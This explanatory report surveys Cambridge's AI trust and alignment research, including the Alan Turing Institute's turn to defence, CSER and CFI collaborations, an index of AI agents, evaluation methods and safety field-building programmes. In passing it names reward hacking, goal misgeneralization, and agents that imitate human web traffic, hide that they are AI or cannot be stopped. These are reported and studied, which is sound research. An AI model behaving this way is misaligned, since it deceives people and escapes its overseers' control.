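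Weller suggested in 2017 that society might reasonably accept a self-driving car that passed strict safety tests and rarely crashed, even if nobody fully understood it. This argument is stronger for a car, which meets most of the hazards of driving within a few million miles, than for the hospital's agent. If the agent does something disastrous on one night in 1,000, a trial of 100 nights has about a 90% chance of missing it. A longer trial would help if the failures were random, but not if they depended on something that never happened during the trial, such as an urgent patient arriving by car. Finding that kind of fault requires deliberately varying the conditions or examining the agent's internal workings, and studies of how people use the agent do neither.

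## The Alan Turing Institute and Cambridge

Weller is also head of safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London, where he works on trust. Several other Cambridge academics hold roles there. In 2025 the government began pressing the institute to focus on defence and national security, and it was unclear how much of its research on explanation, fairness and reliance could continue.

### What a link to the institute consists of

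Cambridge helped found the Alan Turing Institute but does not run it. The institute is a charity whose trustees are legally responsible for it. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* listed nine trustees in late 2025, with Douglas Gurr as chair. Cambridge's formal tie to the institute is now its membership of the Turing University Network, which the institute launched in 2023 for any British university interested in data science and AI.

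In practice, Cambridge and the institute are linked mostly through people who divide their time between them. Senior academics keep their Cambridge posts and spend part of their time on the institute's work. PhD students can go there for nine months while keeping their Cambridge supervisor, and C2D3 names three who did so in 2025–26, one each from Engineering, the Computer Laboratory and applied mathematics. In shorter projects called data study groups, a company, charity or public body brings a problem and some data, and a team of mostly PhD students and postdocs works on it for a week or two. The institute pays a researcher to settle the scope beforehand and lead the team.

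These arrangements need very little commitment from either side. A student's placement ends after nine months, and the student's research carries on in Cambridge.

### Three appointments with similar names

Several job titles include the name "Turing" and depend on different organisations. The table shows the Cambridge holders that C2D3 listed in January 2026.

| Appointment | Who awards it | Cambridge holders |
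|---|---|---|
| Leadership role at the institute | The institute | Mark Girolami, Adrian Weller, Jon Crowcroft, Richard Turner, Alexandra Brintrup |
| Turing Fellow | The institute, in a yearly competition | Angela Wood, Matthew Juniper, Michael Inouye |
| Turing AI Fellow | UKRI, with the institute and the government's science department as partners | Zoubin Ghahramani, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Neil Lawrence, Adrian Weller |

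Girolami holds a Cambridge chair in civil engineering and became the institute's first chief scientist in October 2021. According to the University of Cambridge's *Mark Girolami*, he had previously led its programme on data-centric engineering, whose main funder is the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity. Crowcroft, from the Computer Laboratory, is "researcher at large", a title that does not tie him to any one programme. Turner leads research on AI weather prediction, which is also the subject of the postdoc job in his Cambridge group.

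In July 2026 the University of Cambridge still described Weller as head of safe and ethical AI, and Girolami as chief scientist. But the same month the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a permanent "Chief Scientific Officer" to set its scientific direction, so Girolami may have been about to hand over the role. C2D3's January list is the latest confirmation of Crowcroft's role.

Turing AI Fellowships are research grants, and fellows do not have to work for the institute. EPSRC runs the current schemes with government money. In November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new fellows, who will share more than £39 million. Seventeen of the awards went to experts in other subjects who want to use AI, and the other three are meant to attract leading AI researchers to Britain. Inouye, who works on health data and was already a Turing Fellow, is one of the 20. The project closest to Cambridge's work on trust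 is at Oxford, where the physicist Jocelyn Monroe will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy systems for detecting extremely rare events.

Weller holds a fellowship in trustworthy machine learning and, separately, a leadership role at the institute. The institute could close its safe and ethical AI programme without ending the fellowship.

Ghahramani's fellowship supports the programme on robust AI that he leads with Ferenc Huszár. A *robust* system keeps working when conditions differ from those in training, which the triage model failed to do with the baby. The programme's clearest result so far is research capacity, such as the research post on cooperation between humans and AI. Findings are harder to attribute to this funding, because a paper from either group may draw on several grants.

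### From a broad strategy to a minister's letter

In March 2023 the Alan Turing Institute (2023) published its Turing 2.0 strategy, promising to apply data science and AI to some of society's "thorniest challenges". The strategy covered defence, the environment and health, along with skills training and public debate. A year later EPSRC (2024) published its five-yearly review of the institute. The review panel praised the institute's work and saw clear value in having a national institute, but recommended changes. The government announced a further £100 million for the institute in 2024.

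In December 2024 more than 90 staff at the institute signed a letter saying they had lost confidence in its leadership. During 2025 managers closed projects and consulted staff on concentrating the institute's work. According to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament that the aim was to have fewer projects, in line with the existing strategy, and that the institute was handling the matter itself.

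In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's board to propose a shift towards defence, national security and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain can build and control itself. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that Kyle wanted research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. He also asked for visible help with government missions and more collaboration between disciplines.

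Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, and whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission that the institute's leaders had misused public money. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that in the institute's reply on 15 August, Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to expand defence work. They also said they would continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

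Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reports that Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, saying it was the "right time for new leadership". Two weeks later Vallance told Parliament that the institute had made progress but still had to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects".

The institute launched a new research programme in late October. Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025) says it came after "a raft of resignations" and a major reorganisation. The programme kept all three earlier subjects. Its defence mission was to develop AI tools to protect energy, transport and other utilities from cyberattacks, and its environmental work was to give Britain its own forecasting capability. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) adds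 that the board had asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, to advise on supporting the government's defence and intelligence plans.

### "Not yet satisfactory"

UKRI published the results of an independent review in April 2026. The reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence, but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, they made five main recommendations:

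- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more open governance, including how the institute sets priorities
- a return to outside scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with the organisations that have a stake in the institute, including seats for them on the board
- an agreement with EPSRC on how to judge value for money

UKRI gave the institute and its incoming chief executive until September 2026 to produce a plan and measures of success, which independent assessors would then examine.

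The institute began to change before that deadline. The July advertisement made the new chief scientific officer responsible for convening a scientific advisory board, which addresses the recommendation on outside advice. Of the five other vacancies advertised alongside this post, three were in defence and national security and two in the environment. The institute was also hiring for a new defence research centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage.

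On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money and judged that the institute was on the right trajectory. This was probably the assessment that UKRI had promised in April. The finding is good news for an institute that some critics wanted to close, but the institute may still fall short of satisfactory.

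The Alan Turing Institute still works on several subjects. In an October 2026 job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, it listed its mission areas as the environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. Health, one of its three subjects a year earlier, was missing. The post also had to serve a set of "Transformative Resilience Goals", which may be how the institute fits several subjects into a single mission. For example, flood forecasting can count as resilience because floods cut off power and transport.

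### Should a national institute specialise in defence?

Supporters of the narrower mission can cite Kyle's test. Cambridge can study explanations or uncertainty with its own staff, so a researcher who does the same work in London adds capacity but not much that is new. Defence research, however, often needs classified data, secure computers and staff with security clearance. It would be wasteful for every university to acquire these separately, and many academics would not want them on campus. The test could also explain the 2026 verdict, because an institute could support many excellent projects and still be poor value if universities would have done most of them anyway.

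But work outside defence can also meet the test. Linking hospital records across the country to study a rare disease is too big a job for most universities, and a company might see no profit in it. The institute also has commitments to other funders, such as the Lloyd's Register Foundation, which paid for engineering research. A charity's trustees cannot simply treat such commitments as a distraction from what a minister wants.

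Secrecy is a more serious problem for research on trust. Outside researchers found the limits of dropout and of reward-model ensembles because the original teams had published their methods and results. They could not do the same for a classified system. Security clearance also makes recruitment harder. Applicants for the chief scientific officer's job had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, the clearance for regular access to top secret material. This clearance normally requires long residence in Britain, so it rules out many of the internationally recognised scientists the institute hoped to attract.

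Independence is another concern. Researchers working on safe and ethical AI sometimes have to conclude that a public body should not use a system. An institute that has just changed direction under threat of losing its funding is in a weaker position to say so, particularly if that body is the Ministry of Defence.

The evidence for focus and better management is stronger than the evidence for choosing defence. Staff, ministers and reviewers all criticised how the institute was run, though they disagreed about what was wrong. Kyle chose defence nine months before the reviewers recommended much the same thing. The reviewers may have reached that view on the merits, but by then the institute had already accepted the change and started to reorganise around it.

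### The effect on Cambridge's research

There is little sign so far that the reforms directly damaged trustworthy AI research at Cambridge. The university employs Weller and Zilka, UKRI pays for the Turing AI Fellowships, and Cambridge's PhD students have separate funding. A university page still listed Weller in the safe and ethical AI role three months after UKRI's review. That listing is weaker evidence than a budget would be, because the programme could have lost staff or projects while he remained its head.

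The institute's new plans also cover some of this subject. The October advertisement offered £96,000 to £115,000 for someone to lead a team that will train, adapt and evaluate British language models, with work on interpretability and independent evaluation. The institute's reasons included that relying on outside companies' models limits how closely Britain can examine them for safety. A team that trains its own model can inspect the weights and knows exactly what data the model learned from and in what order, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did in their experiments on training order.

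The institute plans only "medium-scale" training, though, and Anwar and colleagues' experiments on small networks are a reason to doubt that its findings would apply to the largest commercial models. The team could still test commercial models from the outside, but the AI Security Institute already does that.

The new mission suits some questions about the hospital's triage model better than others. An attack that shut the model down during a crisis would clearly be a matter of national resilience. A tired nurse accepting a wrong score for a baby, or a model being less accurate for women, would be harder to fit under the mission, especially now that health is no longer on the list of missions. Cambridge researchers can still study these problems, but they may have to find partner hospitals and trial funding elsewhere.

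## Work shared with the existential-risk and future-of-intelligence centres

The Engineering department's links with two other parts of the university, CSER and CFI, depend mostly on people who hold roles in both places, as do Cambridge's links with the Turing. Some of these links require much more commitment than others. A nominal affiliation may be only a line on a web page, while co-authorship means that people finished at least one piece of work together. Joint supervision commits two academics to the same student for three or four years, and a joint post can commit two departments to the same person for decades.

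Krueger's formal link to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was nominal. CSER lists Krueger as a research affiliate, a title Krueger also held at Mila and at a centre in Berkeley, and shows one related paper. Bhatt's slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, list an associate fellowship at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) alongside a full-time job at New York University. Weller had a closer tie to CFI. By 2018 Weller was a senior research fellow both there and in the Machine Learning Group, according to a news item from the company Aitia (2018).

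Joint supervision leaves fewer public traces than papers or posts. The known arrangements for Krueger's students stayed inside Engineering.

### A post in Engineering and CFI

In July 2025 the University of Cambridge advertised a permanent job in both the Information Engineering Division and CFI, *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025). The person appointed would teach on Engineering's master's course in machine learning and on CFI's courses in AI ethics. Their research could be on the ethical use of machine learning, AI safety, fairness, explainability or interpretability. Applicants had to send a writing sample of up to 10,000 words, which is more usual in the humanities than in engineering.

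Miri Zilka was appointed to the assistant professorship. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Miri Zilka* lists it in both Engineering and CFI, so the post is separate from the machine learning one that CBL advertised in the same month. Zilka already worked in the Machine Learning Group and was an associate fellow at CFI, and the appointment made that connection permanent.

Zilka's recent papers are about AI in searches for missing people and what limits police forces should set on their use of AI. This work needs both engineers and people who study institutions. Although the advertisement mentioned AI safety, the appointment strengthens Cambridge's research on trust more than its research on alignment.

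### Anticipating harm from agents

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known paper with authors from both Engineering and CSER. It is about systems that act with less and less human direction. Chan and colleagues judge how *agentic* a system is and avoid defining an agent. They consider a system more agentic when people specify less of its method, it affects the world more directly, it acts more as if it had a goal, and it plans further ahead.

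The hospital's triage model scores low on most of these because it produces one number and a nurse decides what to do. The overnight bed agent scores higher on all four. The hospital tells it what to achieve but not how, it moves patients itself, and filling a bed at midnight limits its options at three. A factory robot can run for months without an operator but have little agency in this sense, because it only does what its programmers specified.

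Chan and colleagues argue that the harms of increasingly agentic machine learning systems should be studied before they occur. Developers do not fully control what a system does, even when it has no bugs, because they specify a task and the system learns how to do it during training. Companies and armed forces also have strong reasons to build more agentic systems, and many researchers openly aim to. Chan and colleagues expect some harms to be delayed or spread across society, and others to come from people losing collective control over decisions or from a few people gaining too much power. They also expect harms that nobody has identified yet.

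Chan and colleagues argue that calling software an agent does not excuse its makers. Responsibility stays with people, much as an employer can be liable for hiring someone carelessly. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the human labour and choices behind a system. Chan and colleagues share the concern about hidden labour but draw the opposite conclusion, because people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they hand decisions over to machines. The comparison with employers works well when one company builds and runs a system, but it helps less when several companies each control a part.

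Fourteen of the paper's 22 authors listed Cambridge as their affiliation. At least six of them worked or studied in Engineering: Krueger, Langosco, Krasheninnikov, Weller, Bhatt and Collins. Only John Burden named a centre, CSER. None named CFI, although Weller had a role there and Burden's later papers come from there. The other seven listed only the university.

The paper lists Krueger, Alan Chan at Mila and Tegan Maharaj at Toronto as contributing most to its direction, and it does not list Burden among the main writers. It is therefore better evidence of Krueger's ties to Canada than of a working partnership with CSER.

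### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

In 2023 Chan and colleagues wrote that highly agentic systems had not yet reached the public on a large scale. Three years later there were enough of them to catalogue, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Leon Staufer, who led the work, was a master's student at CFI and the only one of the nine authors at Cambridge. Another author, Yawen Duan, had also worked on the 2023 paper.

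Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. These criteria draw partly on work by Chan and colleagues. The product also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent. A developer could qualify as prominent if, for example, it was valued at $1 billion or more.

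The researchers then looked for 45 items of information about each agent, 1,350 in all, by searching public sources and writing to the companies. They found nothing for 227 of these items. The gaps were much more common among the eight items about each agent's safety, which included outside testing, protective limits and known incidents.

| Type of agent | Products | Safety entries with no public information |
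|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues found no testing by outsiders for 23 agents, and for 21 they found no sign that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. Six agents imitated ordinary human web traffic. Four that could act on their own had no documented way for a user to stop them.

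Nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one family could affect many products at once. A safety test of the underlying model is weak evidence of what happens after another company adds memory, tools and permission to act. Responsibility for business agents is also split between the company that sells the platform, which cannot foresee every use, and the customer who sets up the agent, who cannot inspect the model. If the hospital's bed agent moved the wrong patient, each could reasonably blame something the other controlled, and the comparison with employers does not settle that case.

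Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a company may have safeguards that it does not describe. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The exact counts also deserve some caution, because the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty entries and slightly more missing safety information for browser agents than for business agents, the reverse of the order in the table. The large gap between what companies publish about abilities and about safety does not depend on these differences.

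### Predicting success from demands and abilities

CFI also has its own technical group, which studies how to test AI systems. Its members include Burden, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, who also works in Valencia. Their main criticism of ordinary tests is that an average score does not reliably predict how a model will do on individual questions or other tests. For example, a model that gets 80% on one mathematics test may fail an easy question on it and do badly on another test.

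Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proposed first rating the questions used to test AI systems. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with worked examples at every level. One classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It may rate 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

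GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 collections of tests. Five people also rated a sample of them and reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus.

The next step measures a model's abilities on the same scales. For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions where no other demand is higher, and plot how often the model succeeds at each level. They fit an S-shaped curve, which has the general form

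$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}}$$

where $d$ is the demand and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. The ability $a$ is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If $k$ were 1.5, it would answer about 87% of level 3 questions correctly and 26% of level 5 questions.

The ability is a better measure than an average score because it does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would push that below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and so the ability, would stay the same.

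Comparing the two profiles can also explain why a model fails. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is nearly twice the average demand, but it will probably fail because its second ability is below the second demand.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 language models. Each program takes the 19 numbers for a question and estimates its model's chance of success. They scored the programs by *AUROC*, the probability that a program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

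The program using demand ratings scored an average of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on whole collections left out of training. A language model that the researchers trained to predict success from the text of each question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new collections. The language model needed 300 hours on a powerful chip for each model studied. The program using demand ratings needed four seconds on a laptop processor, not counting the time taken to produce the ratings.

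The paper has since appeared in *Nature*. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the partner organisations, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be a misreading of the 2025 version's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The AUROC for new tasks was 0.85, and neither figure is the share of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time but had an AUROC of only 0.5.

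On new collections, the predictions lost the most accuracy for models that reason step by step. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, already got 84% right. Models have improved much since then, so the method now needs harder questions more than better statistics. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller, cheaper test sets.

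The main limitation for alignment is that measuring a system's abilities does not reveal its goals. The ambulance-first scheduler could have put a walk-in stroke patient first, but a profile of its abilities would not show that it would fail to do so. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's co-authors suggests extending the scales to *propensities*, or what a system tends to do, and expects this to be useful for testing alignment. A propensity scale would still need test cases in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, like the mazes with the cheese moved.

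### Six kinds of evaluation

The CFI group has also surveyed the wider field of AI evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and research cultures, and identifies six main approaches. A few papers fit more than one.

| Approach | What the evaluators do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on standard tests | 72 |
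| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 18 |
| Construct-oriented | Infer underlying abilities from the answers | 15 |
| Evals | Look for dangerous or harmful behaviour | 13 |
| Verification and validation | Seek guarantees of reliable behaviour | 10 |
| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use a system | 4 |

Burden and colleagues picked papers partly for variety, so these numbers do not represent the whole field. They still suggest that researchers rarely measure whether staff do better with a system than without it, which is what matters most to a hospital. Searches for dangerous behaviour are more common, but failing to find a fault does not show that a system is safe.

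People in different fields also use the same words for different things. A regulator may use "capability evaluation" to mean a check for dangerous abilities, while a company buying software may mean a test of whether it can do a particular job. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring abilities and for identifying risks. Hernández-Orallo has joined the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office, according to the researcher's website, and can raise the problem there directly.

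The survey has some connection to Engineering through its model example of real-world impact research, a study of how helpful people find language models for mathematics, which Collins led with Zilka, Bhatt and others. But Burden and colleagues deliberately left out interpretability, explainability and studies of how people react to AI. This keeps the survey manageable but excludes much of what Krueger's students and Weller's group worked on.

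### The joint programme and its leaders

CSER and CFI jointly run a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility, which aims to make the long-term effects of AI safe and beneficial. It studies possible extreme impacts, looks for measures that would reduce the risks, and works with governments and companies to put those measures into practice. In one of its projects, a role-playing exercise, participants explore how states, companies and other groups might respond to advances in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the programme and also leads projects on governing AI with researchers in China (Centre for Science and Policy, *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*).

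The two centres' leaders come mostly from outside machine learning. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, moved from Helsinki to become CSER's director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. Amadae has written with CSER's Shahar Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons. At CFI, Stephen Cave is academic director and Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is executive director. According to the institute's *People*, Cave co-directs the institute, which houses both centres, with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing. Korhonen also directs CHIA.

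### How much did the two sides exchange?

The centres were an early audience for alignment research at Cambridge. Their researchers were publishing on early warning signs of advanced AI in 2021, the year Krueger arrived, and few other people at the university studied such risks full time. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote the survey of 18 unsolved problems with Anwar and Krueger. One account gives the centres much of the credit for alignment at Cambridge and also calls them its early home, but "home" is too strong, because Krueger's students and computers were in Engineering and most of the money came from donors outside the university.

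The rival account is that technical and policy researchers worked side by side with little exchange. The technical papers for which Krueger's group is best known, on goal misgeneralization, the definition of reward hacking and ensembles of reward models, had no authors from either centre. The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme lists nine papers in *Futures and foresight*, and neither Krueger nor Weller is among the named authors. That list covers only one of the programme's themes, so it could miss some shared work.

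At least four publications since 2023 have had authors from both the departments and the centres: the agentic harms paper, the survey of unsolved problems, the demand scales paper and the 2026 *Science* article on replacing the Turing test. That is about one a year, and several of the links are weak. The demand scales paper had 25 authors, of whom seven were at CFI and one, Collins, was in Engineering. Collins also co-wrote the agentic harms paper and the *Science* article, so three of the four links depend partly on one person. Zilka's is the only clear case of a permanent post shared between a department and a centre.

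These counts support the side-by-side account for alignment, but much less for trust and evaluation. Four of the nine papers on the joint programme's list have both Ó hÉigeartaigh and members of the evaluation group as authors. Technical and policy researchers therefore did work together inside the centres, which suggests that the division was not really between technical work and policy. However, the evaluation group's main technical partners were in Valencia and at Microsoft.

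Krueger's group worked on tests that separate what an agent can do from what it pursues, a distinction that a scale for propensities would need. Krueger had moved to Montreal six months before the CFI researchers published their scales for abilities in March 2025.

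## Student and early-career programmes

Krueger's group offered PhD places to people who already knew they wanted to work on alignment. Organisations outside the university help people reach that point, and have continued to do so since Krueger left. This work is called *field-building*: increasing the number of people and organisations able to work on a problem. In AI safety, it has roughly four stages. A newcomer is introduced to the subject, learns skills such as examining a neural network, does a first research project with a mentor, and then looks for a job or a PhD place.

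### The programmes and who runs them

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) runs courses and a part-time mentorship programme called MARS. CAISH is housed under Meridian, an organisation that has an office in central Cambridge and also takes visiting researchers. ERA, a separate organisation, runs a full-time fellowship. None of these programmes belongs to the university, although "Cambridge" appears in several of their names.

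| Programme | Stage | Time | Pay and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISH Fast Track, early 2025 | Introduction and skills | Six weeks, 3–5 hours a week | Unpaid; food at workshops |
| MARS V, July–October 2026 | First project | One week together, then 8–10 weeks remotely, at 8–15 hours a week or more | Unpaid; travel, lodging, meals and computing |
| ERA, January–March 2027 | First full-time project | Ten weeks | £10,000, plus travel, visa support and meals at work |
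| Meridian visiting researchers, spring 2026 | Between a first project and a job | 3–12 months | Workspace and research management |

Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* was open to students and working people, including those with no background in AI. It began with introductory workshops. Participants who completed the assignments well enough could continue to more specialised workshops, some on policy and others involving programming. They had to attend at least four of these to finish.

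The university was more directly involved in a lecture course that Meridian produced in autumn 2025 with C2D3, the university centre that also manages the relationship with the Turing. According to C2D3's *Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems*, the lectures took place twice a week in the Engineering department. The 16 lectures started with how language models work and went on to the risks from more advanced systems. Meridian has put the recordings online.

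MARS, run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), gives small teams a mentor and a research project. It has become much more international. For the second round, in January 2025, CAISH's *MARS 2.0* offered participants £100 towards travel and was aimed mainly at people in Britain. By the fifth round, in 2026, CAISH was paying for flights, and its *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026) went to computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana. That round opened with a "sprint week" in Oxford, as CAISH (2026) had told mathematics students there. An events listing, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026), dates the sixth round to December 2026.

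A MARS participant who works 8 to 15 hours a week for 8 to 10 weeks spends 64 to 150 hours on the project after the sprint week, and can fit this around a degree or a job. An ERA fellow working 40 hours a week would spend 400 hours over ten weeks and has to be in Cambridge throughout.

Nandini Shiralkar founded ERA in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge. It grew out of a student group, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, and its early fellows worked on nuclear weapons, biosecurity and extreme climate change as well as AI. In 2024 it shifted its focus to AI. The next round runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, with separate tracks for technical safety, governance, and technical governance. Applicants write short essays, which take about two hours, and ERA interviews roughly the top 20%. The strongest candidates have a second interview, and ERA contacts their referees. It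 matches fellows with mentors only after admitting them, so that fellows can help shape their own projects. The best fellows may stay on for six months or more in a funded research post.

Meridian's visitor programme is for people who have finished a course or fellowship but don't yet have a research job. The first round, in April 2025, lasted a week, which participants spent turning ideas into grant proposals. By the spring 2026 round, visitors could stay for up to a year, and Meridian's *Visiting Researcher* listed graduates of MARS and ERA among the people Meridian wanted.

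### People from the departments

Most of the university's involvement comes from individual students and staff. Usman Anwar, who did much of the work on Krueger's survey of unsolved problems, has also been a research manager at ERA, a job that involves helping fellows plan and finish their projects. Krueger led discussions of papers at CAISH members' meetings. ERA named Krueger's lab and CFI as close partners and valued them as sources of mentors.

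Edward Young, a PhD student in Engineering who researches computational models of the brain, gave lectures on language models in the department with CAISH. Young's profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy describes a move into AI safety research. In this case, field-building gave someone already in the department a way to change subject, rather than bringing in a newcomer.

The departments are less prominent among the mentors. The invitations to Purdue and Oxford listed twelve mentors for MARS V, from places such as Harvard, the University of Cagliari and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. None was listed with a post at the University of Cambridge, though the invitations described only some of the round's more than 20 projects.

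### From an application to a paper

MARS applicants first fill in a general form, and some then take a coding test or do a written assignment. In 2025 Cambridge AI Safety Hub let mentors set further tasks, choose their own teams and withdraw if they found no suitable applicants. It paid mentors $30 an hour, while participants were volunteers. Teams started work together during the sprint week and then met their mentors weekly.

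One early MARS collaboration led to *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference. The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for a small transformer whose task was to pick the largest number in a short list.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, that takes $64^4$ runs, or about 16.8 million. Someone who understands how the network finds the largest number can instead show that the method must work for a whole class of lists at once. This proof is much shorter, but it may guarantee less. If the argument covers only 90% of lists, it guarantees only 90% accuracy, even when the network is right 99% of the time. The researchers found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful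 explanation gave a stronger guarantee. This provides a way to score explanations of a network, which interpretability research often lacks. It would be hard to use on a large model, because the small errors an explanation leaves out add up.

MARS introduced some of the authors to each other and paid for computing and periods of in-person work, but the paper's acknowledgements credit funding from the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, with making the project "possible at all". The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, gave advice throughout, and two research offices in Berkeley hosted some of the authors. MARS can fairly list the paper among its results, but so can at least three other organisations. Adding up the papers that such programmes report would therefore count some of them several times.

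### From the programmes to a new organisation

Geodesic Research, a non-profit founded in July 2025, has roots in all three organisations. Its directors are Puria Radmard, the neuroscience PhD student who co-led a team at Meridian, and Cameron Tice, who had finished a master's degree at Cambridge and worked as an ERA research manager. Kyle O'Brien joined them through the ERA fellowship. The team later recruited Nathalie Kirch, whom they met through ERA, and Nathaniel Mitrani, who met Radmard at a talk hosted by CAISH.

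Radmard and Tice already had project grants of $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from the AI Security Institute. Meridian acted as Geodesic's *fiscal sponsor*, an established body that receives and manages money for a project that is not a legal entity. Geodesic then asked for $450,000 on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to cover six months of costs, mostly salaries. Part of the money was to let Radmard pause the PhD and work full time. The AI Security Institute was already providing computing worth about $500,000.

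The team studies whether the text used early in a language model's training affects its later behaviour. According to Tice, they first found that models trained on text about misaligned AIs became less aligned. Choosing the text more carefully made models better aligned, and the improvement persisted through the training that turns a model into an assistant.

Geodesic has since become more cautious. Long reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at difficult tasks, can gradually undo the improvement. Geodesic is now looking for a way to train models just before reinforcement learning so that the effects last. It tests this by putting open models through the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use. It reports that AI companies already use similar methods, citing Anthropic's recent work as an example. This shows that the idea is useful to companies, but not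 that they took it from Geodesic.

When Geodesic announced that it was leaving Meridian to become a separate organisation, it was hiring four more technical staff, and a grant from Coefficient Giving was nearly final. This account is better evidence for the programmes than most testimonials because it names the introductions that led particular people to work together. Radmard and Tice might have met anyway, since they were at the same university and interested in the same subject.

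### Do the programmes produce researchers?

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports that ERA has supported more than 200 people. It quotes 12 fellows and lists 27 alumni with their employers, which are mostly think tanks, government bodies and research non-profits. ERA chose people who now work on AI risk, so the list shows where fellows can end up but not how often. The percentage of all alumni who work on AI risk would be unfair to ERA, since many early fellows came to study other dangers.

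When ERA published an earlier set of career profiles, it said that they were not meant as proof of impact and that it might publish an in-house evaluation later. In autumn 2025 it was advertising a job that included working out how to measure the programme's effects. CAISH has named major conferences that accepted papers by MARS participants, but readers cannot calculate a success rate from this list without knowing how many teams produced nothing.

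*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside analysis, examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 84 from ERA. Seventeen of the ERA group went on to another fellowship and only eight had done one before, so ERA seems to come fairly early in people's careers. Some of them may have moved between short placements because there were no jobs. A reader of the analysis suggested a more favourable explanation, that some people need six months, or about two fellowships, to change career.

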